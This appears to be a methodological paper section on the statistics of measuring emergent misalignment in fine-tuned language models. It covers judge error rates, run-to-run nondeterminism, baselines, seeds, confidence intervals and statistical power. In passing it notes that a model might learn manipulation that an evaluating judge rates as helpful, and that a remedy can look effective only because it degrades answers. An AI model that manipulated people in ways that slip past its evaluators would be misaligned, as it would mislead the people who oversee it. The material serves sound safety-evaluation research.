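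Kaplan argues that such errors matter much less when the aim is to detect a change. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after the change, they cancel in the comparison. The formula shows that this is partly right. Rearranged, it reads

observed rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate.

Subtracting one arm from the other removes the first term, but the true difference is still multiplied by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.78. A remedy that cuts misalignment from 20% to 10% appears to cut it from 17.6% to 9.8%, a drop of 7.8 points. The measured effect has the correct direction but is too small, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise.

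Kaplan's own classifier shows the shrinkage. On a published set of medical answers of known quality, it flagged 77% of the harmful answers and none of the correct ones. When a model trained entirely on harmful advice answered new medical questions without reasoning first, the classifier labelled 54% of its answers harmful. If the classifier was equally sensitive to those answers, about 70% of them were actually harmful.

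A judge with very low sensitivity can make a remedy impossible to test. If the 39 answers GPT-4o flagged in the financial-advice experiment were exactly the misaligned ones, then Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged two, would have a sensitivity of at most 5%. A remedy that halved the misalignment would lower Llama's count only from two to one.

The errors do not cancel if the judge changes between the arms, or if the treatment changes how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a remedy eliminates a true misalignment rate of 4% but also makes the model blunter, and the judge misclassifies bluntness as hostility, which raises its false-positive rate from 2% to 5%. The observed rate would be 5.1% before the remedy and 5.0% after it, so a fully effective remedy would appear to do almost nothing. Kaplan names another exception, a change that the judge cannot detect. If training teaches a model a kind of manipulation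 that the judge rates as helpful, both arms get the same score.

If a judge's error rates are known, a researcher can calculate the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate and divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The error rates have to be estimated from answers that people have labelled, and a small set of labels gives only rough estimates. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 100 acceptable answers, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide to correct an observed rate of 3%.

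Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the misalignment rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled answers support. Their method adds a little bias but reduces variance, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. No method can use labels from only one arm to detect that the judge makes different mistakes on the other.

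### The same request on another day or server

Identical requests to the same model can produce different answers, even at temperature 0. Commercial services process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. If two word fragments are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

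Zhu and Zhang measured how often a model gives the same reply to identical requests, both within a day and across days. They prepared 100 requests, each asking a model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent exactly the same bytes five times a day on two days. They counted two replies as agreeing only if both ranked all ten solutions in the same order. Two runs on the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of the requests, and two runs on different days on 80.0%, so waiting a day made no measurable difference.

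A second round over five days gave almost the same result, with 81.5% agreement within a day and 81.0% across days. One day was less stable, at 78.0% compared with 82.5% on the best days, and nothing recorded beforehand distinguished it from the other days. The problem appeared at all four providers, where agreement within a day ranged from 74% to 88%.

They also ran a model on their own hardware, using software intended to give the same result at any batch size. On a quiet server, 1.28% of the rankings differed between runs. With eight other concurrent streams of requests, 10.75% differed. Load alone can therefore cause as much instability as they saw on commercial services, though this test doesn't show that it was the cause there.

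An exact match of ten positions is a strict test, and most of the differences were small, so these figures don't mean that an average alignment score would move by 20%. In an earlier replay, only 78 of 100 rankings matched exactly the next day, but 95 had the same solution in first place, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions were in the same order. Ordinary repeats of a misalignment test also include any random variation from batching.

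Repeats within one session would miss a shift that affects the whole session, such as a software update between the two arms. The information that providers return with each answer is a poor guide to such shifts. Some providers include a fingerprint, a code that identifies the system's configuration. Zhu and Zhang found that two of the four providers returned no fingerprint, one returned 19 different ones in a day, and one returned the same fingerprint throughout while about 12% of its rankings still changed. They recommend reporting whether a study used a model name alone, a version the provider had pinned, or weights the researchers hosted themselves.

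The simplest protection is to alternate requests from the two arms within one session, so that any change in load affects both. When this is impossible, the null comparison must also use runs from different sessions. Kaplan had to compare some fine-tuned models that ran on different server instances. The unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 percentage points between instances, so he did not treat differences of that size as a change in behaviour. Generating new answers would have produced part of this spread even on a single instance, but the threshold doesn't need to separate the two causes because the arms differed in both their answers and their servers.

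### Harmless fine-tunes and training seeds

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour whatever the data contain. Comparing a model trained on harmful data with the original model therefore mixes the effect of the harmful content with the effect of fine-tuning itself. To separate the two, the reference should be the original model fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind and amount.

The choice of reference model can change the result a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood. The original model scored 75.5%, a version fine-tuned on secure code scored 83.0%, and a version fine-tuned on insecure code scored 63.5%. The insecure-code version therefore scored 12.0 points below the original model but 19.5 points below the secure-code version. The choice mattered much less on their own alignment benchmark,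 where the insecure-code version scored 14.8 points below the original model and 13.4 points below the secure-code version.

The bias can also go the other way. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 79% after training on correct medical advice and 62% after training on harmful advice. Someone who compared the last figure only with the first would attribute the whole 25-point fall to the harmful advice, although training on correct advice seems to account for about a third of it. That share is uncertain because, with only 35 requests, the difference between 87% and 79% is within the noise.

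A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model still needs to compare it with the original, since users will experience the side effects whatever caused them. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that their reference can hide harm that secure-code training does by itself. If the remedy is extra training on good examples, the matching null is the misaligned model after the same amount of extra training on neutral text. Several harmless fine-tunes also provide a noise floor, as in the gate of *Alignment Forecasting*, because the differences among them show how far fine-tuning on harmless content moves the score.

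Two training runs on identical data can differ because the random seed sets details such as the order of the examples. The table gives some of Schreiber and Goldstein's results for two seeds. Each figure is the average score after secure-code training minus the average after insecure-code training, so positive values mean insecure code made the model worse.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
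| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (not significant) | −0.37 |

Three of the 11 models tested with both seeds showed significant emergent misalignment with only one of the two. This doesn't prove that the seeds behaved differently. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the 5% threshold in the first run (*p* = 0.051), and if both runs were about equally precise, their results differ by only about 1.5 standard errors.

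The results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are better evidence that training runs differ. Insecure code appeared to make the model worse aligned in the first run (*p* = 0.057) but significantly better aligned in the second (*p* = 0.038). The published *p*-values imply that the two results are about 2.8 standard errors apart, more than sampling new answers alone would usually produce. Still, a gap that large would appear by chance in at least one of 11 models about one time in twenty.

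Pooling the pairs from all 11 models gives a standard deviation between runs of about 0.53 points, which includes the randomness of the answers. If every model were equally variable, which is doubtful, a single run would have to exceed about 1.2 points to stand out. Averaging two runs lowers that threshold to about 0.8. The average for Qwen3-235B clears the lower threshold, although neither of its runs clearly exceeds 1.2 alone.

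Two or three seeds can confirm a large effect or expose a training method whose results vary widely, but they can't show that a method is stable. Kaplan trained two of his Qwen fine-tunes a second time. The measured shifts were −1.2 and −2.3 points for one, and −12.1 and −12.4 for the other. The standard deviation pooled from these two pairs is only 0.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6.

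Comparing two training methods from a few runs each is harder still. With two runs per arm, the difference between the averages must exceed 4.3 times the estimated standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. Three runs per arm lower this to 2.3 times, and five to 1.5 times. Extra seeds are necessary for claims about a dataset or training method, but not for claims about only one set of weights.

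### Prompt length and other shared settings

A test setting can change the measured difference between two arms even when it is the same in both. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the harmful training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates this in Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and attributes much of the disagreement to how misalignment is tested. The standard questions are short, and lengthening the prompts substantially changed the amount of misalignment measured. A remedy may therefore appear more or less effective on short prompts than on longer ones, and repeating the short questions can't reveal this.

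Reasoning had a similar effect in Kaplan's experiments. When Qwen reasoned before answering, a version trained on 75% harmful advice was only 1.2 points less aligned on self-interest questions than the version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off for both, the gap between the same two models was 30.4 points.

If a setting like this differs between the arms, the null has to include that difference. For example, a remedy that adds a long system prompt changes the input's length as well as its content, so the untreated arm should get a neutral system prompt of the same length.

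## What one average over a few dozen generations can show

In the running example, the average of 71 has a standard error of 3.2 points, which reflects only how much the average would vary if the model answered the same eight questions again. A claim about how the model behaves in general also has to account for the choice of questions.

### The variance of one average

An alignment score is the model's overall mean, plus the amount by which this question's mean differs from it, plus the amount by which this answer differs from the question's mean. Suppose question means vary with standard deviation *B*, answers to the same question vary with standard deviation *W*, and the researcher asks *Q* questions *K* times each. The average then contains *Q* independent question deviations and *Q* × *K* independent answer deviations. Independent variances add, and averaging *n* independent values divides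 their variance by *n*, so

(standard error)² = *B*²/*Q* + *W*²/(*Q* × *K*).

In the running example this is 15²/8 + 20²/40 = 28.1 + 10 = 38.1, which gives a standard error of 6.2 points. If the conclusion concerns only these eight questions, their means are fixed, so the term *B*²/*Q* drops out and the standard error is 3.2 points.

Dividing the standard deviation of all 40 scores, which is 25, by √40 gives a standard error of 4.0. This would be correct for 40 different questions with one answer each. Using it for eight questions is a common mistake, because it is too large for a claim about those eight and too small for a claim about questions in general.

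Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. The researcher doesn't need to know *B* and *W* separately. In the running example, the eight question averages have an expected standard deviation of √(15² + 20²/5), or 17.5, so the standard error is 17.5/√8, which is again 6.2. With only eight averages, the 95% interval should use 2.36 standard errors (from the *t* distribution) instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 56 to 86. The interval for these eight questions alone runs from about 65 to 77.

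The same problem arises when different questions are related. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Which standard error to report

The smaller standard error is right when both sides of a comparison use the same questions and the claim covers only those questions. Examples are a noise floor for two runs of one test and a check that a software update has not changed a model's answers to a fixed test.

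The larger one is right for a statement such as "this model's average alignment score is 71", because readers will take it to describe the model, not just eight prompts. It is also right for a comparison with a published figure based on different questions.

The larger standard error still relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. If researchers picked the questions because they provoke misaligned answers, the average will be biased, and no standard error measures that bias. Researchers can satisfy the random-draw assumption by writing a pool of questions and drawing from it at random. If the claim concerns only a pool of 48 questions and the researcher draws eight, the term *B*²/*Q* is multiplied by 1 − 8/48, which lowers the standard error from 6.2 to 5.8.

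### More questions or more answers

The table applies the formula to several designs, with the same spreads of 15 and 20 points.

| Design | Answers | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for questions in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, 3 answers each | 24 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 questions, 5 answers each | 40 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 questions, 2 answers each | 40 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 40 questions, 1 answer each | 40 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
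| 50 questions, 1 answer each | 50 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 8 questions, 100 answers each | 800 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Forty answers to 40 different questions give a more precise estimate for questions in general than 800 answers to eight questions. With eight questions, the standard error can't fall below 15/√8, or 5.3 points, however many times each is asked. Asking 23 questions once each gives a smaller standard error.

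The first few repeated answers to each question reduce the variance of the average most. Miller gives the example of a test with right-or-wrong answers in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller recommends stopping once *W*²/*K* is much smaller than *B*².

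Asking each question only once also has a drawback, because the researcher can't separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers. Without that separation, the researcher can't calculate the smaller standard error or see whether a bad answer was typical for its question. Collecting two answers to each question solves this problem with a modest loss of precision, from 4.0 to 4.6 points in the table.

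Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between answers to the same question, even though it would take less compute than repeating questions. In a true-or-false version of his example, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variation between questions. The increase equals the variation removed, so the total stays the same, and repeating questions no longer reduces it. The change can also shift the average. For example, a question that gets a vicious answer one time in ten at temperature 1 will probably never get one at temperature 0.

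### Questions that share a source

Test writers often enlarge a small set of questions by rewording them, as Kaplan did when he turned 30 questions into 180 prompts. The *design effect* measures how much precision is lost by using related items instead of independent ones. With *m* items from each source, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. In the running example, each question is the source of five answers and ρ is 225/625, or 0.36. The design effect is therefore 2.44, so the 40 answers are about as informative about questions in general as 16 independent ones.

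Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether researchers can predict this loss before they run an evaluation. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which creates versions of school arithmetic problems by changing details in a template. Across repeated draws, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each of 100 problems came from its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

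Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on other questions. With that value, the design effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the evaluation drew its templates from a small pool, which made the score from 100 separate templates unusually stable. Accounting for the size of the pool raised the prediction to 3.49.

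The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project were only slightly alike, with ρ around 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random. Published results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

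These are tests of ability, and no comparable figures exist here for misalignment questions. If paraphrases were as alike as the versions of an arithmetic template, Kaplan's 180 prompts would give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The value of ρ also varies by model, ranging from below 0.01 to above 0.07 across systems on SWE-bench. An aligned model answers nearly every question well, so a pilot on one reveals little about how much the questions will differ for a misaligned model. The pilot should therefore use a misaligned model similar to the one in the main experiment.

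Estimating ρ from the evaluation's own results works badly when the tasks come from few sources. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. With tasks from two projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from one project they never did, because there was no second project to resample.

### Rates and zero counts

A misalignment rate is also an average, with each answer scored 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if not. But when the rate is low, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average is unreliable, even if the answers are independent.

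For a rate *p* from *n* answers, the estimated standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2 misaligned answers out of 40, the nominal 95% interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes negative rates, which are impossible. With none out of 40, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never misbehaves. But a model with a true rate of 2% gives 40 clean answers in 45% of runs, so the interval contains the true rate only about 55% of the time.

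Even when a test finds no misaligned answers, it sets an upper limit on the misalignment rate. A model with true rate *p* gives 40 clean answers with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 7.2%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 7.2%. The approximation 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers, gives 7.5%. Bringing the limit below 1% requires 299 answers, all of them clean.

The table compares four methods of calculating a two-sided 95% interval. The upper limits for zero are higher than 7.2% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

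| Method | 0 misaligned of 40 | 2 misaligned of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% |

The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. The interval therefore still has width when the observed rate is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the rate before the test, and updates it with the counts. A uniform prior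 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, also performed poorly. It can't help with a zero count, because resampling 40 clean answers always gives 40 clean answers.

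The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues understate how inaccurate the normal approximation is for misalignment tests, where true rates are often close to zero and the approximation is at its worst. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide in practice.

That last judgement depends on what the interval is for. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, while Wilson averages close to 95% but can fall short at particular rates. With 40 answers and a true rate of 0.4%, a single misaligned answer puts the whole Wilson interval just above the true rate, so coverage is only 85%. This error exaggerates the misalignment, which may be acceptable in a safety check, but a study that claims to have found misalignment has good reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

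The choice of prior is also debatable. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior so that the data determine the result. They acknowledge that more specific priors can give narrower intervals but are hard to justify and can bias the result. When they simulated models whose true rates clustered in a narrow range, the uniform prior made the intervals too wide for small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the samples grew.

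If a model gives no misaligned answers in 40, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 7.0% on its rate of misaligned answers. A prior equivalent to having already seen 98 clean answers would lower that limit to 2.1%, but the lower figure would depend mostly on the prior, not on the 40 answers. A researcher who uses such a prior should therefore also report the limit from the uniform prior.

None of these four intervals accounts for repeated questions. If the 40 clean answers come from five answers to each of eight questions, the 7.2% limit is valid for the average rate on those eight, even if their individual rates differ, but not for questions in general. If a model always misbehaves on one question in ten and never on the rest, eight random questions would miss the problem 43% of the time, compared with 1.5% for 40 questions. If the model might always misbehave on some questions and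 never on others, eight clean questions support an upper limit of only 31%, however often the researcher repeats them.

For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. In their simulations, it was the only method that reached the intended coverage at every sample size. Researchers can also treat repeated answers to one question as a group.

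### Answers that drop out

Discarding incoherent answers shrinks the sample, often by more after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues found that the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and by 23.0 points for Ministral-3-14B. They warn that the remaining answers may be skewed.

Suppose 10 of 40 answers are incoherent and 4 of the other 30 are misaligned. The reported rate is 13%, with an exact interval from about 4% to 31%, but both describe only coherent answers. The rate among all 40 would be 10% if none of the ten discarded answers expressed anything misaligned and 35% if all of them did. Collecting more answers narrows the interval but not the gap between 10% and 35%. The same calculation for Haseeb and Tahir's medical model, with 56 misaligned answers and 35 incoherent ones out of 144, gives a range from 39% to 63%.

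Discarding incoherent answers can also make a remedy look effective when it has only damaged the model. Suppose a model gives 40 coherent answers, 8 of them misaligned. If a remedy turns 4 of those 8 into gibberish and changes nothing else, the misalignment rate falls from 20% to 11% (4 of 36), although no answer has improved. Reporting the number of coherent answers in each arm would expose this.

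Refusals require the same choice. Domingues and colleagues keep them in the denominator for behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, where refusing is the aligned response. They exclude refusals for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal contains no claim to check against the facts. With 4 misaligned answers, 16 refusals and 20 other answers, the rate is 10% with refusals included and 17% without them.

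### The average score or the rate

Converting scores to a rate discards every difference between scores on the same side of the cut-off. An answer that improves from 35 to 95 leaves the rate unchanged, as does one that worsens from 29 to 0.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the 40 scores in each arm are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. About 5% of answers then fall below 30 if the average is 71, and about 3% if it is 77. The 6-point rise in the average is 1.1 times the standard error of the difference between the arms. The expected number of misaligned answers falls from 2 to 1.2, and this fall in the rate is only about half its standard error. Detecting the change through the rate would take about five times as many answers as detecting it through the average.

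If instead every answer scores either 10 or 90, as in the earlier noise-floor example, the average is 90 minus 80 times the rate, so the average and the rate give the same information. Real misalignment scores often fall between these cases, with a large group near the top and a smaller one near the bottom.

The rate is more useful when different kinds of change would give the same average. If the average falls from 90 to 84, every answer could have become slightly curter, or 7.5% of answers could have dropped from 90 to 10. Only the second change is likely to alarm anyone, and the rate distinguishes it from the first.

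The rate of misaligned answers can also be more sensitive than the average when such answers are very rare in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave none in 10,000 answers, so its true rate is very probably below 0.03%. If one of 40 answers after fine-tuning is misaligned, the probability of seeing that with no change in the rate is at most about 1%. The same answer lowers the average by only 2 points, which ordinary variation would easily hide. The average is usually the better measure of a moderate shift across many answers, while the rate suits claims about rare and serious failures. Researchers should choose the measure before seeing the data, because picking whichever one shows an effect makes false alarms more likely.

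### Moving the cut-off

A rate also depends on the cut-off. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took model organisms with emergent misalignment and trained each one to agree with itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on its own revised answers. To test how much the cut-off matters, they recalculated the misalignment rates at five cut-offs from the same stored scores, using about 509,000 answers from 20 evaluations before the training and 75 after it.

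| Answers count as misaligned below | Average change in rate | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 30 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the cut-off, but its size more than quadruples across the five choices. The claim that the training reduced misalignment in these runs would hold at any of them, but the claim that it reduced the rate by 4 points would depend on which one was used.

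The identical results at 25 and 30, and again at 35 and 40, suggest that the judge mostly gives round numbers such as 20 and 30. If so, counting answers scoring exactly 30 as misaligned would change the effect from −4.3 to −6.7 points. Round scores would also explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the treatment of boundary scores matters.

Africa and Mani conclude that the training mostly removed borderline answers, with scores between 20 and 40, and left the worst ones largely intact. The changes in the table don't establish this by themselves. More answers fall below 40 than below 20, so training that halved the number of answers at every level would also produce a larger drop at the higher cut-off. Distinguishing these two explanations requires the starting rate at each cut-off.

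The near-unanimous direction also needs some caution. The 75 runs share 20 starting measurements, so if one starting rate was too high by chance, several runs would look like improvements. The rate fell in 72% of the study's 160 runs on emergent misalignment. The 75 rescored runs seem to include few with effects near zero, where a change of cut-off is more likely to reverse the sign.

Robustness can also mean that a ranking stays stable. Domingues and colleagues re-rank their eight models under 15 combinations of three coherence cut-offs and five alignment cut-offs, and correlate each new ranking with the original. This suits a leaderboard, but individual models can change places even when the correlation is high. If two neighbours among the eight swap, the rank correlation is still 0.98. Four of the models have overall scores between 0.197 and 0.236, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible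 shift, so their order is the easiest to disturb. The top model scores 0.565, far above the next at 0.306.

A researcher who has stored the raw scores can repeat the analysis at several cut-offs without generating or judging more answers. The main result should still use a single cut-off chosen in advance.

### When a few questions carry the result

The 15-point spread between questions in the running example could come almost entirely from one question. If seven questions each had a mean of 76 and one had a mean of 36, the overall average would be 71 and the standard deviation between questions would be 14. If a treatment then raised the low question's mean from 36 to 84 and left the others alone, the overall average would rise by 6 points to 77, the same result as a 6-point improvement on every question.

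Larger question sets can hide the same pattern. Suppose a researcher asks 48 questions, six on each of eight subjects, and repeats each question 15 times for a total of 720 answers. The model misbehaves in 60% of its answers on medical emergencies and in 1% of its answers on everything else. Its overall misalignment rate is 8.4%, and without the medical questions it is 1%.

| What the calculation treats as independent | Standard error of the 8.4% rate |
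|---|---|
| 720 answers | 1.0 points |
| 48 questions | 2.9 points |
| 8 subjects | 7.4 points |

Treating all answers as independent makes the result look precise, but if the subjects are the independent units, the data are almost useless for predicting the rate on a new set of subjects. That rate depends on whether the new set includes another subject like medical emergencies. The overall rate is precise for these 48 questions, but it still describes the model poorly, because the model has a serious problem in one area and almost none elsewhere.

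Domingues and colleagues evaluated 104 fine-tuned models with the eight standard questions and with separate tests for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. The rate on the standard questions was a good guide to the overall amount of misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical standard rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce.

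On a scale from no change to the worst possible shift, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions across eight models, but discrimination rose by 0.18. More answers to the standard questions would not have revealed that increase. When the answers do show misalignment, listing the number of misaligned answers to each question requires no more data, and recalculating the overall rate with each question or subject left out in turn shows whether the result depends on any one of them.

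## When two small-sample averages differ

The 6-point rise in the running example is smaller than the noise floor of 8.8 points, so noise could easily explain it. The test would miss even a true improvement of 9 points, just above the floor, about half the time, because the observed difference falls below the true one as often as above it.

### What to observe and what to look for

Chemists have long had to distinguish these two numbers. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US standards institute, applied eight published methods for calculating the "detection limit" to the same radioactivity measurement. The largest result was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. In 1968 he proposed separate definitions. The *critical level* is the observed value above which a researcher may claim a detection. The *detection limit*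 is the true value at which the measurement has a stated probability of exceeding the critical level.

For two arms, the critical level is the noise floor, and the detection limit is the *minimum detectable difference*. In the running example each average has a standard error of 3.16 points on the eight fixed questions, so the difference has a standard error of √2 × 3.16, or 4.47. The two numbers are

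critical level = 1.96 × 4.47 = 8.8 points,

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × 4.47 = 12.5 points.

The extra 0.84 is there because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. If the true difference is 12.5, the observed difference will therefore exceed 8.8 in 80% of studies, a probability called the study's *power*.

Currie's working factors allow 5% false alarms and only 5% misses, and they count differences in just one direction. In the running example, they would give a critical level of 7.4 points and a detection limit of 14.7 points. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher decided beforehand to treat a fall in alignment the same as no change.

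An observed difference of 10 points counts as a detection because it is above the critical level, even though it is below the minimum detectable difference. Ellison (2019), in *The edge of reason*, a technical brief for analytical chemists, stresses this point because people often wrongly require a result to exceed the detection limit. The opposite mistake is to plan a study around the critical level, which gives the study only 50% power. Adding the 2-point shifts between sessions from the earlier example raises the critical level to 10.4 points and the minimum detectable difference to 14.8.

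### How many answers a difference needs

If the claim covers only the questions asked, the number of answers per arm is

*n* = 2 × *W*² × (2.8/δ)²,

where *W* is the standard deviation among answers to the same question (20 points here) and δ is the true difference to detect.

| True difference | Answers per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 16 |
| 12.5 points | 40 |
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |
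| 2 points | 1,570 |

The 80% power level is a convention, and a team that considers a missed safety problem worse than a false alarm may want higher power. According to Kaplan, the minimum detectable difference grows by a factor of 1.16 for 90% power and 1.29 for 95%. Keeping the same detectable difference at 90% power takes about a third more answers.

### Comparing the arms question by question

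If a claim is about questions in general, pairing, which means giving both arms the same questions, reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions. A question that provokes bad answers lowers both averages, and subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes the shared part.

Two things survive the subtraction. The answers are still random in both arms, and a treatment may help more on some questions than on others. Write *T* for the standard deviation of the true differences across questions. With *Q* questions and *K* answers to each in each arm,

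(standard error)² = *T*²/*Q* + 2*W*²/(*Q* × *K*).

Suppose *T* is 8 points. The running example then gives 64/8 + 800/40 = 28, and a standard error of 5.3.

| Design and claim | Standard error | Critical level | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 8 questions, claim about those 8 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Same 8 questions, claim about questions in general | 5.3 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| Different 8 questions in each arm, claim in general | 8.7 | 17.1 | 24.5 |

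Miller recommends subtracting one arm's average from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. With eight differences, the multiplier is again 2.36, which raises the critical level to 12.5 points and the minimum detectable difference to about 17.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two arms' question means. If both arms have the same spread *B* between questions and a correlation *r*, then *T*² = 2*B*²(1 − *r*). With a *B* of 15, a *T* of 8 requires a correlation of 0.86. At a correlation of 0.5, *T* would be 15 and the minimum detectable difference would be 19.4.

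Pairing gains nothing when one of the two models is aligned, which is common in misalignment tests. An aligned model scores near the top on every question, so its question means barely vary and can't correlate with the other model's. When an aligned model becomes misaligned, the drop on each question therefore depends almost entirely on the misaligned model's score. The same is true of the rise when a remedy works completely. Pairing is most useful for comparing two similarly misaligned models, such as an untreated one and one with a weak remedy.

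### Sampling noise and question noise

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both terms of the paired formula on more than 100,000 pairs of models. He calls the randomness of the answers *prediction noise* and the variation between questions *data noise*. Prediction noise was larger than data noise in most paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question greatly increased power.

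He illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Observed difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

Wang describes these as detectable differences, but he calculates them with 1.96 standard errors, so they are critical levels. A true difference would have to be about 1.43 times as large, or 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last, to be found 80% of the time.

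Pairing results by question helps most when the models are closely related. In one case, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Resampling the questions separately for each run showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the results gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

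The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total. All Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. In Kaplan's misalignment data, the models' own randomness dominated. Differences between questions in how far the model shifted accounted for none of the variability in a comparison with a 1-point shift, and 25% in one with a 43-point shift.

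This changes the advice on repeated answers. Earlier, asking the same eight questions 100 times did little for the precision of a single average. In the paired comparison it cuts the minimum detectable difference from 14.8 to 8.4 points, because the shared differences between questions have dropped out. But more repeats can't bring it below 7.9. Rearranging the paired formula as Miller does gives the number of questions needed:

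*Q* = 2.8² × (*T*² + 2*W*²/*K*)/δ².

To detect a 5-point difference, the researcher needs 272 questions asked once each, or 71 asked five times each. With 20 or fewer questions, no number of repeats is enough.

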